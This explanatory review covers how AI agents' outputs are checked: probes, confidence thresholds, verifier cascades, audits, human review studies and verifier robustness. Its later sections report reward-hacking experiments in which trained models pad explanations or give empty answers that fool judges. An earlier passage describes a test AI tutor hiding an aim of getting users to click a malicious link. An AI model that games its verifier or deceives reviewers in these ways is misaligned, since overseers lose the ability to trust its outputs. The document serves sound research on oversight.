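A probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether a model's output is correct from its activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads or writes text. Running a probe adds almost no computation if the model is already running. *MCAIR* (2026) reports 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds per score, compared with 1 to 3 seconds for a call to a model judge. But training a probe requires labelled runs, and the user needs access to the activations, which companies with closed models do not normally provide.

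*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests. Its AUROC was 0.88 on 444 programming tasks, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based on prompt length. Because the probe runs before the model has written any code, it must be detecting how hard the task is for that model rather than a mistake in the code.

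*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such scores can be. If an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten, a predictor that gives every attempt at a task the same score has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but 0.50 within each task. On large sets of agent runs, a predictor that used only task difficulty reached 0.945 overall. Probes and other monitors that used the early part of a run scored 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks. Stopping bad runs early would have been worthwhile only at about 0.84 to 0.93.

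A difficulty score can still help decide which tasks a person should review, but it can't help choose the best of several attempts at one task. Anyone who evaluates a probe should therefore run the agent several times on each task and report the AUROC within tasks as well as overall.

### Setting a threshold for escalation

The simplest escalation rule trusts a judge's stated confidence. A user who wants 85% agreement with people accepts every verdict with a stated confidence of at least 85%. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested this rule with GPT-4, now an old model. On two of four data sets, the accepted verdicts did not reach 85% agreement in any trial.

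Selective prediction sets the threshold from labelled data instead. For a target error rate of 5% among accepted outputs, it works as follows:

1. Set aside labelled runs that played no part in building the verifier.
2. List some thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the labels.
3. At each threshold, count the n runs that the verifier accepts and the k of those that are wrong. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value u at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors in n runs is 5%.
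4. Loosen the threshold until the upper limit first exceeds 5%, and use the last threshold that passed.

| Accept if score is at least | Runs accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% |

In this made-up example, the user should choose 0.90. At 0.80 the observed error rate is well below the target, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 5%. Stopping at the first threshold that fails prevents the user from trying many thresholds and choosing one that passed by luck. The strictest threshold has to accept at least 59 runs, because 58 correct runs out of 58 would still leave the upper limit on the error rate just above 5%.

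Conformal risk control is a related method that limits the share of all runs that are both accepted and wrong. With n labelled runs, the user picks the loosest threshold for which

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

With 1,000 labelled runs and a target of 2%, k can be at most 19. This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because if the verifier accepts half of all runs, 2% of all runs is 4% of the accepted ones. The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of labelled runs the user might have drawn, whereas the stepwise method gives 95% confidence in the threshold actually chosen.

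Similar methods exist for other kinds of verdict. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) replaces a judge's single score with a range, and the ranges met their 90% coverage target for all 16 combinations of judge and criterion. A wide range is a reason to escalate. To choose among several attempts, *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first makes a shortlist that very probably contains the attempt people would prefer, then picks from it or abstains.

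### When the guarantee stops holding

These guarantees assume that new runs come from the same agent and the same mix of tasks as the labelled ones, and that the labels are right. A change in the task mix alone can break them. Suppose an agent is right on 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct runs and 10% of wrong ones on both kinds of task. If 20% of tasks are hard, 1.8% of accepted outputs are wrong. If users start to trust the agent with harder work and the share of hard tasks rises to 60%, 5.0% of accepted outputs are wrong.

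In this case the user gets a warning without extra work, because the share of runs that the verifier accepts falls from 79% to 64%. But if a new agent's mistakes are fewer and more convincing, as Iyengar found with stronger models, the acceptance rate can stay the same or rise while errors among accepted outputs increase. The verifier can change too, since companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Letting an agent retry after each rejection also changes the mix of accepted runs from the one the user measured. After any of these changes, the user needs new labels.

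### What a cascade saves

A cascade checks every run with a cheap verifier and sends only the uncertain ones to a better verifier. SWE-Verifier's gate did this for single steps. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂ and a share e of runs needs both, the average cost is c₁ + ec₂, so cascades save most when few runs need the second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a misuse-detection cascade in which a probe screened traffic before a language model did. The cascade kept most of the language model's performance and cost little more than the probe alone.

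Cascades cut cost more easily than they improve accuracy. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, a cascade starting with Jev matched the best language-model judge at less than half the cost on seven of nine data sets. But with inexpensive language models as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the threshold in hindsight. Jev's confident mistakes never reached the second judge, which would usually have made the same mistakes.

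The following hypothetical cascade has two model stages and a human stage. An agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 9,000 are correct. As in the earlier cost example, an escaped defect costs $200 and human reviewers miss 20% of the defects in the runs they review.

| Stage | Price per run | Runs checked | Correct runs accepted | Wrong runs accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge | $0.01 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 10 | $100 |
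| Strong verifier | $1 | 3,990 | 2,400 | 50 | $3,990 |
| Person | $10 | 1,540 | 600 | 188 | $15,400 |

Checking costs $19,490, and the 248 defects that escape bring the total cost to about $69,000. Having people review everything would cost $140,000, including the cost of the 200 defects they would miss.

Using the small judge first saves $5,910 compared with having the strong verifier check every run. Each wrong run that the small judge accepts but the strong verifier would have sent to a person costs $150 on average (80% of $200, minus the $10 review). About 39 such runs, or 4% of the agent's 1,000 failures, would cancel the saving. The strong verifier's error rates should be measured on the runs that the small judge sends to it, because these are harder than average.

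### Auditing what was accepted

Nobody looks at the 8,460 outputs that the two models accept, so without a random audit the user would not notice if the error rate rose. If people check 500 of these outputs at random and find no defects, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 3/500, or 0.6%, by the rule of three. In the example, 60 of the 8,460 are wrong, a rate of 0.7%, so perfect reviewers would find three or four defects on average and would find none only 3% of the time.

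These reviewers are not perfect, though. If they miss 20% of defects, a clean audit only shows that the rate of defects they can find is below 0.6%, so the limit on the true rate is 0.75%. The audit also costs $5,000, most of what the small judge saved, so it makes sense to spread it over time. If the true error rate jumped to 2%, perfect reviewers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one defect within about 150 audited outputs.

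It is better to sample each stage separately. The strong verifier accepted 50 of the 60 wrong outputs that the two models accepted between them, but a simple random sample of 500 would include only about 145 of the outputs it accepted. Sampling more of those would give a more precise estimate for the stage with most of the machine-accepted defects. The 60 are only a quarter of all the accepted wrong outputs, however, because human reviewers passed another 188.

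## How well people check agents' work

The cost examples so far assumed that human reviewers miss 20% of the defects in the work they check. Most companies that deploy agents depend on human reviewers, but in two recent experiments people failed to catch or correct about 40% of the agents' wrong answers.

### What companies do

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. The main survey results come from the 86 practitioners who had an agent in production or in a pilot. Of those who answered a question about evaluation, 74% had people check the output, 52% used model judges and 42% used fixed rules. About 39% combined people with model judges. The study also found that 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

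The 74% only shows how many teams use human evaluation at all, because respondents could tick several methods. Pan and colleagues describe it as the share of teams that depend primarily on human evaluation. The question had 31 respondents, which gives a 95% interval of 57% to 86%, and many of them probably came from the researchers' own professional networks. A survey like this also can't show how many errors the teams' reviewers miss.

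Every interviewed team that used a model judge also had people review some of the work. Two teams sent outputs to experts when the judge's confidence was low and checked a random sample of the rest, much like the cascade with an audit described earlier. One of these two teams builds an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. Without human checks, that team would learn of a mistake only when a payment failed or a patient's approval was late.

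Newer figures cover one product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. New users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the increase small.

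The 93% approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 93% of requests were harmless. To tell careful users from careless ones, someone would have to count how many of the requests they approved were harmful.

Interviews give a better idea of how people review. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before a run, planned the work with the agent, watched it and reviewed the result. Many found the agent's code hard to review, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This is risky, since Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests rejected 20% of the patches that had passed a benchmark's own tests.

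### Can a better interface help?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI, a web agent that displays its plan, actions and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three people noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

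The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. This ranking is tentative because each format was tested on different tasks, with only 23 judgements of wrong answers per format. The checklist also took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per answer, compared with six and a half for the others.

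The third study combined the checklist, the assumptions and the links in one interface. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and an ordinary trace for the other four. The second experiment in the table comes from *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), which found that an average web run had 12 steps, but only three contained evidence for the answer. The HANSEL system uses a language model to pick out the relevant pages, then reopens them live with the agent's searches and filters in place. For example, if an agent has looked for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and change it on the page.

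| Interface | Wrong answers handled correctly | Average time | Confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace | 13 of 24 (54%) | 233 s | 4.17 |
| Checklist, assumptions and links | 13 of 24 (54%) | 221 s | 4.60 |
| Answer, source links and trace | 17 of 28 (61%) | 168 s | 4.82 |
| HANSEL | 19 of 28 (68%) | 130 s | 6.05 |

The HANSEL study had 14 participants and reports times only for the tasks they got right. Participants had to submit the correct answer, so anyone who spotted an error but couldn't fix it counted as failing.

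Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose slightly with the new interface, from 73% to 77%. Their averages imply that participants caught 13 wrong answers with each interface but wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface, so the gain came entirely from correct answers. Participants caught errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds instead of 271. However, when they missed an error, they were more confident in their verdict, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

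One reason may be that the checklist repeated the agent's account. The researchers wrote it by hand and gave a green tick even to requirements the agent had wrongly recorded as met. An interface that got its ticks from an independent verifier might do better, and testing one would be a natural next experiment.

HANSEL's gain on wrong answers is two answers out of 28. Treating the judgements as independent gives a 95% interval from a loss of 18 percentage points to a gain of 32. HANSEL also missed 14% of the pages that annotators considered evidence. Participants never left the interface in half of the tasks they got right with HANSEL, so in those tasks they relied on its selection being complete.

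Saving review time is worth less if it makes reviewers miss more errors. In the earlier costed example, when people review everything, each extra percentage point of missed defects costs $600 per 1,000 runs. HANSEL cut review time by 22%, which would save $2,200 of the $10,000 review bill, but missing four more percentage points of defects would cost $2,400. Neither study was large enough to detect such a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference between catch rates of 70% and 60%, a study would need about 350 wrong answers per interface, or about 90 people who each judge four wrong answers with each interface.

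### Why people accept wrong answers

Participants often judged whether the agent's method sounded sensible but did not check how well the agent carried it out. In the second of the three studies, people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the steps looked reasonable or logical. Others checked the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. A sensible plan is weak evidence that an answer is correct when most of an agent's mistakes are in the details.

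People can also rely on an AI's answer instead of thinking for themselves. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave 46 people questions that GPT-5-mini had been least confident about, along with its two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. When the model's main answer was wrong, participants adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

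Despite the 61% figure, there is no sign that the suggestions did harm on average, since people answered 19% of those questions correctly without suggestions and 25% with them. But the suggestions helped mainly when the model was right, raising accuracy from 44% to 61%. The participants were also members of the public answering questions, so the results may not apply to experts who review agents' work.

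Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain by being right. On this view, overreliance is partly a sensible response when checking is tedious and mistakes have little consequence for the checker. Xu and colleagues similarly found that suggestions helped when they were easy to check, for instance because they showed the reader what to look for in a long story. On laborious questions, people tended to use wrong suggestions as a shortcut. An explanation therefore needs to make checking quicker, and a longer one may make it slower.

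Rare errors may be particularly easy to miss. In laboratory searches of simulated baggage, people miss a larger share of weapons when few bags contain one. In the model of optimal checking time described earlier, a fully rational checker also looks less carefully as errors become rarer. In both interface experiments, half of the answers in the table's comparisons were wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Someone who reviews an agent that is right 95% of the time may do worse. A student could test this by mixing the same wrong runs into sets where 50%, 10% or 2% of runs are wrong. The 2% set would take a lot of reviewing, since it would need 49 correct runs for each wrong one.

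Frequent requests for approval make the problem worse. If one request in 100 is harmful, a user who approves all of them without reading will be right 99% of the time and rarely get feedback that would change the habit. Developers call the result approval fatigue.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who hand work to an agent get less practice at it, which makes them less able to notice when the work is wrong or to take over. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasions when it fails. Agents also make checking harder because they produce plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, while users are trying to do their own work.

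They also describe a feedback loop. Companies use approvals to train and evaluate agents, and a tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. Training on those approvals would produce more such summaries, which would make careful review even harder.

The argument is plausible. Several experiments have shown people relying too much on AI, but the evidence that working with language models erodes skill is thinner. It includes developers' own accounts of losing focus and measurements of brain activity in people writing essays. A direct test would track people who review agents' work over several months, measure how many planted errors they catch at the beginning and the end, and compare them with a group that keeps doing the work by hand.

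One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The Claude Code figures partly support the objection, since experienced users approve fewer individual steps but still interrupt the agent. The figures do not show whether those users interrupt at the right moments.

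Mitchell and colleagues write that better explanations and logs are part of the solution, but that people need attention and skill to use them. The interface experiments support this caution, since both new designs made people faster and more confident without clearly helping them catch more errors.

### Where a person adds most

Human review can be worth paying for even when reviewers miss many defects. If they missed 40% of defects in the costed example, reviewing everything would cost $34,000, including the cost of the missed defects, compared with $60,000 for shipping everything unchecked. Using the better verifier first would lower the total to about $30,000.

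People are most useful when they know something the model doesn't. In one set of conversations that Xu and colleagues used, an AI tutor sometimes had a hidden aim, such as getting the user to click a suspicious link. Overall accuracy was similar, at 83% for people and 82% for the model. But people were better at spotting attempts to coax information out of someone, and the model was better at spotting technical threats, so dividing the work between them could have helped.

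Deciding which cases to give to people is difficult, however. Across eight sets of questions, people were right and the model wrong only 8.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between their answers by confidence scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. On the questions where the model was least confident, people working alone were right 28% of the time and the model 38%, so sending all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy.

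This matters for the common practice of sending uncertain cases to a reviewer. When a model has low confidence, it may be wrong, but a reviewer won't necessarily do better. Experts might, and the companies in the production survey mostly used experts. A team can find out by testing its reviewers on a sample of these cases with known answers.

Splitting a check into small questions for people can also go wrong. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each item into subtasks and send the uncertain ones to a person. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini broke the conversation into ten questions about gardening, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

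Some judgements depend on the user's circumstances or preferences. The right answer for the aquarium passes depended on whether the family lived in Washington State and which days they planned to visit, since prices varied. Another participant asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, got five of the six, and considered that good enough. A verifier could flag such questions or prompt the user to answer them, but it can't settle them from the trajectory.

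When a person checks also limits what they can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch a wrong value in a later tool call. In the flight rebooking, the customer might approve a plan to move the flight to 7 March, and the agent might then enter 8 March in the tool call. A confirmation screen showing the booking number, date and fee from that call would let the customer catch the mistake before paying. If an action is easy to undo, a review afterwards may be enough.

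### Designing the review

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, which guards against the anchoring that may have affected the CUAVerifierBench labels. A reviewer can spend a minute listing what a correct result must include, rather than redoing the whole task, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent. For the rebooking, the list would include the right booking, the new date, the correct fee and the customer's consent.

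Evidence that showing an agent's assumptions helps people catch errors is mixed, though participants in the interface studies liked it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, and the rest did both or neither.

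People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but the difference was statistically significant only against the group that considered changes to a step. A statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks gave the opposite result, with the assumptions group's odds of an accurate judgement 55% lower than those of the group with no prompt. The model also gave higher accuracy on tasks with errors, although raw accuracy was lower on those tasks. Both reversals would make sense if the model was predicting inaccurate judgements, so the adjusted result needs checking before anyone relies on it. Participants rated the question about changing a step as more helpful, even though that group accepted flawed work most often, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between review designs.

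An interface should also show what the agent failed to find. One participant preferred the checklist because the other two formats made the output seem certain even where evidence was missing. Links should lead to the original page or database row, since the agent's summary can repeat its mistake.

If agents asked for approval less often, people would have more attention for the requests that matter. An agent could carry out reversible steps within agreed limits, programs could check dates and totals, and a person could review related changes together. An agent that takes 50 steps to arrange a trip might then ask only before it pays. A step that seems harmless could still do damage, so the team should inspect a sample of the steps that went ahead without approval.

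Reviewers need testing, just as verifiers do. A team can plant known errors in the review queue and count how many its reviewers catch. If they miss 10 of 50, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 33%. The same test helps to estimate how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors and find 12 real ones, the batch probably contained about 20 real errors, so they missed about 8. This assumes that the planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones. Someone has to remove the planted errors before the work ships, and each takes as long to review as a real run.

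Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to decide when someone needs a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that managers could misuse this form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the test without reviewing other work carefully. Telling reviewers that the queue contains planted errors might itself keep them alert, and a trial could measure that effect by telling only half of them.

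### Why human approval is a weak standard

If people miss many errors, a verifier that copies their mistakes will match their judgements better than one that makes no mistakes. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers accept every correct run and 40% of the wrong ones. Three verifiers would then score as follows.

| Verifier | Wrong runs it really accepts | Agreement with reviewers | Kappa |
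|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0% | 92% | 0.71 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 88% | 0 |
| Copies the reviewers' mistakes | 40% | 100% | 1 |

A verifier trained on these reviewers' approvals would learn to accept the 80 wrong runs that they accepted. A second reviewer might not reveal the problem, because both could believe the same plausible account.

This problem affects quick approvals more than human labels in general. People in the interface experiments took about two to four minutes per answer, while labelling each run in Sun and colleagues' OSReward set took 47 minutes, including later reviews. Anyone who uses human judgements as ground truth should report how long people spent on each run, what they could inspect and how many planted errors they caught.

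## Testing whether a learned verifier can be trusted

Agreement with careful human labels shows that a verifier works on the labelled runs. Users then apply it to a newer agent or to harder tasks, keep only the outputs it scores highest, or train the agent on its scores. Any of these uses can make the verifier far less accurate, so each needs its own test.

| Is the verifier accurate on... | Test | Result that counts as failure |
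|---|---|---|
| familiar cases? | Fresh runs by the same agent on the same kinds of task, labelled by people who have not seen its verdicts | The upper limit on its false positive rate is above break-even (12% in the costed example) |
| new agents and tasks? | Runs by agents, and on types of task, that played no part in building it | The rate is above break-even for any new agent or type of task |
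| outputs selected or trained to please it? | Best-of-N with growing N, or training against it, while a better check scores the results | Its scores keep rising while true success falls |
| work it could not do itself? | Tasks with known answers that its own model fails in ten attempts | It accepts wrong outputs about as often as correct ones |

The break-even rate depends on the agent's base rate, so users should recalculate it for each agent. Testing on tasks beyond the verifier's ability requires both correct and wrong outputs, and the correct ones will usually have to come from a stronger agent.

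A learned verifier's success on one test is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. The Universal Verifier, for example, accepted a larger share of wrong runs on new tasks than on the tasks its developers had used, even though the same agent produced both sets of runs.

### Mistakes that the agent and the verifier share

If the agent and the verifier come from the same model family, they may misread a task in the same way. This could explain why Lu, Teehan and colleagues found verification least useful when a model checked its own answers.

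In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), two frontier models judged wrong programs that had passed a weak set of tests. The models were poor at recognising their own mistakes, and even the best judge did much worse on these than on a weaker model's mistakes. Shared blind spots could explain this, but a strong model's errors may also be more convincing to any judge. A further test of whether authorship itself mattered was inconclusive, and the study covered only two models and one benchmark.

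A verifier from an unrelated model family can show how much of a verifier's leniency toward an agent comes from their shared family and how much comes from the agent's mistakes being more convincing. Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of the mistakes made by an agent from its own family and 15% of those made by an agent from another family, a gap of 15 points. If a verifier from a third family accepts 25% and 12% of the same mistakes, then 13 of the 15 points reflect how convincing the first agent's mistakes are, and only 2 reflect the shared family. Without the third verifier, a student might attribute all 15 points to the shared family.

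Studies also disagree on whether judges favour their own work. Zhang cites one in which models were more lenient towards actions that the conversation presented as their own, and another in which models showed no detectable preference for revisions of their own drafts. Choosing a verifier from another model family is a sensible precaution, but it does not make the errors independent, as the overlap between Jev and the language-model judges showed.

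### Why selection finds false positives

Optimisation pressure is how hard people select outputs, or train an agent, to score well with a given verifier. A verifier with very few false positives can still fail under this pressure, because selecting for high scores also picks out the bad outputs it wrongly accepts.

Suppose 70% of an agent's outputs are correct, and the verifier gives each of them 8 out of 10. Another 29% contain ordinary mistakes and score 3. The last 1% contain mistakes that the verifier scores highly, such as a polished report of a booking that never happened, and get 9. With a passing score of 8, this verifier accepts every correct output and only one in 30 wrong ones, so it would do very well in an ordinary test.

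A user now runs the agent N times and keeps the output with the highest score. That output is correct if at least one attempt is correct and none is of the impressive kind, which has probability

0.99^N − 0.29^N

| Attempts (N) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen output is correct | 70% | 95% | 85% | 53% | 37% |

Meanwhile, the average score of the chosen output rises from 6.6 to 8.6, so the output seems to the user to be improving steadily. Retrying until the verifier accepts an output has a fixed ceiling on any one task, but best-of-N can keep getting worse, as Cobbe and colleagues found in 2021.

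A student can run this test on recorded attempts by plotting true success against N. Training puts more pressure on the verifier than best-of-N does because it also changes the agent. Each time a convincing mistake earns a reward, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it, so a mistake that starts in 1% of outputs can end up in most of them.

### Training beside an exact oracle

Researchers usually cannot tell how far training has gone wrong, because they have no perfect score to compare with. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task that provides such a score. A set of rules decides whether an agent may make a particular tool call, and a model has to explain the decision by citing the features of the case that led to it. Each case has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program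 can work out exactly which features settle each decision.

The true score combines precision (how many of the cited features matter) and recall (how many of the necessary features the model cited). Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the true score, and then against flawed verifiers while the exact program scored every output in the background. Before this training, the model scored 0.731 on rules it had not seen. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

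| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact program with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Cannot tell some features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Rewards recall, ignores precision | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
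| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |

One verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Citing every feature always passes this check, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one explanation late in training, it cited eight features when only three mattered. At the end of the first run, the verifier's average score was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. A rubric that gives an agent points for covering each requirement but takes none off for unsupported extras has the same weakness.

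The verifier that checked only the decision failed in another way. The model almost always got the decision right, so nearly every output got the full score, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also tested most of the verifiers on pairs of explanations whose quality they knew. They measured the selection error, which is how often a verifier ranked the worse explanation higher. It was 50% for the verifier that checked only the decision, 21% for the one that encouraged padding, and 2% to 5% for verifiers that blurred features or lacked a rule. A verifier can therefore give the wrong scores and still work well for training, provided it ranks outputs correctly. This test takes little compute because it needs no training.

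Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that verifiers that overrate outputs are the most dangerous. Per unit of selection error that reached the model, these did 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that underrated outputs. But in their table, random misreading at 15% left the model about as bad as padding did. The two differed more clearly in how easy the problem was to notice. Under random misreading, the verifier's scores stayed below the true ones, which would have alerted a developer, whereas with padding they looked excellent.

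In a repeat of the experiment with different software and models, the verifier that encouraged padding again did harm in all ten runs, significantly in seven. The loss was 0.02 to 0.10, much smaller than the original 0.22, and nobody knows why. All the models were small, and the reassuring result for the language-model judge comes from a single run.

### Which flaw an agent finds first

A verifier may have many flaws that its agent never discovers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, using a language-model judge to compare its answers with reference answers. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer that such judges sometimes accept, including stray symbols, introductory phrases with nothing after them, and bare claims to be correct.

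An answer of a given kind can be reinforced only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore predict that the model will first exploit the kind with the highest exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers of that kind × judge's false positive rate for that kind

With 256 answers per step, a kind of answer that makes up 4% of the total and fools the judge 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A kind that makes up 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The model should therefore find the second kind later, even though it fools the judge at a higher rate.

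The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first kind of flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That kind had the highest false positive rate in only six of these runs and was the most common in only two. In six more runs, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of flaws for which exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

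A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

These results come from an artificial setup. The untreated model almost never gave empty answers (19 of 174,760), so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples in most runs. Without these examples, the model did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, an exploit that the judge accepted more readily later replaced it.

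All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, scores each of eight answers to a problem by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If the judge accepts only one answer, that answer scores 2.5, but if it accepts six, each scores only 0.5. A trick that works on a problem the model cannot otherwise solve is therefore reinforced about five times as strongly as it would be on a problem the model usually solves. A pressure test that uses only easy tasks could miss the exploitation.

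### When a noisy verifier is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye reached a more reassuring conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026). According to Zhang, they flipped verdicts at random, with new errors each time, and found that training tolerated error rates of up to 15% with little loss.

Random verifier errors largely cancel out. If a verifier randomly accepts a share a of wrong outputs and rejects a share b of correct ones, a correct output gets an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one gets a. The difference is 1 − a − b, or 0.70 when both rates are 15%, so the agent learns more slowly, though still in the right direction. But a mistake that the verifier always accepts gets a reward of 1, the most a correct output can get, so training doesn't discourage it. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct work, the mistake gets a higher average reward than correct work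 does.

By this reasoning, a test suite that always passes the same wrong programs should do substantial harm. To measure this, Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 programming tasks in two ways. One version earned rewards for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang preregistered the main analyses and ran each version five times for 400 steps.

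The model trained with the weak tests did almost as well on new tasks as the other model. Its solve rate was 0.20 percentage points lower, with a 95% upper limit of 0.75 points on the difference. However, the weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points. Of the 2,821 programs that they rewarded but the extra tests rejected, about 48% contained real bugs. Two other model families gave similar results.

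This case seems to have been so mild because learning one wrong program does not help a model with the next task, whereas padding an explanation or giving an empty answer works on many tasks. In the largest group that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. The share of rewarded mistakes was as high in the first training steps as later on, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake.

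The error rate therefore matters less than whether one trick earns rewards on many tasks and whether the agent already uses it occasionally. An agent can't exploit random errors this way, and the errors in Zhang's tests were specific to single tasks. The verifiers in Arunkumar and Lyu's experiments had flaws that applied to every task. Zhang also cites Egashira and colleagues, who planted systematic errors in arithmetic training and found that the results ranged from performance levelling off lower to collapsing, depending on the pattern of errors rather than their overall rate.

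This explanation needs testing on stronger agents, which might find general tricks that a 1.5-billion-parameter model cannot. Random errors can also be too frequent. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, misreading each of ten features 15% of the time corrupted about 80% of the explanations.

### What the training record cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers can't detect reward hacking from the training record alone, even if they watch rewards and outputs throughout training. The proof compares two worlds in which the verifier gives identical verdicts, but every output it accepts is correct in one world and some are wrong in the other. Training depends only on the verdicts, so it goes the same way in both worlds and leaves the same record.

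The proof assumes that the verdicts are the monitor's only information about correctness. A person who recognises padding in the outputs adds information, and so does a second verifier with different flaws. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out detecting hacking, but the evidence has to come from outside the verifier.

A verifier's acceptance rate can rise while the share of all outputs that are both accepted and correct falls. If the verifier accepts 60% of outputs and 10% of those are wrong, that share is 54%. If it accepts 80% and 40% of those are wrong, the share drops to 48%.

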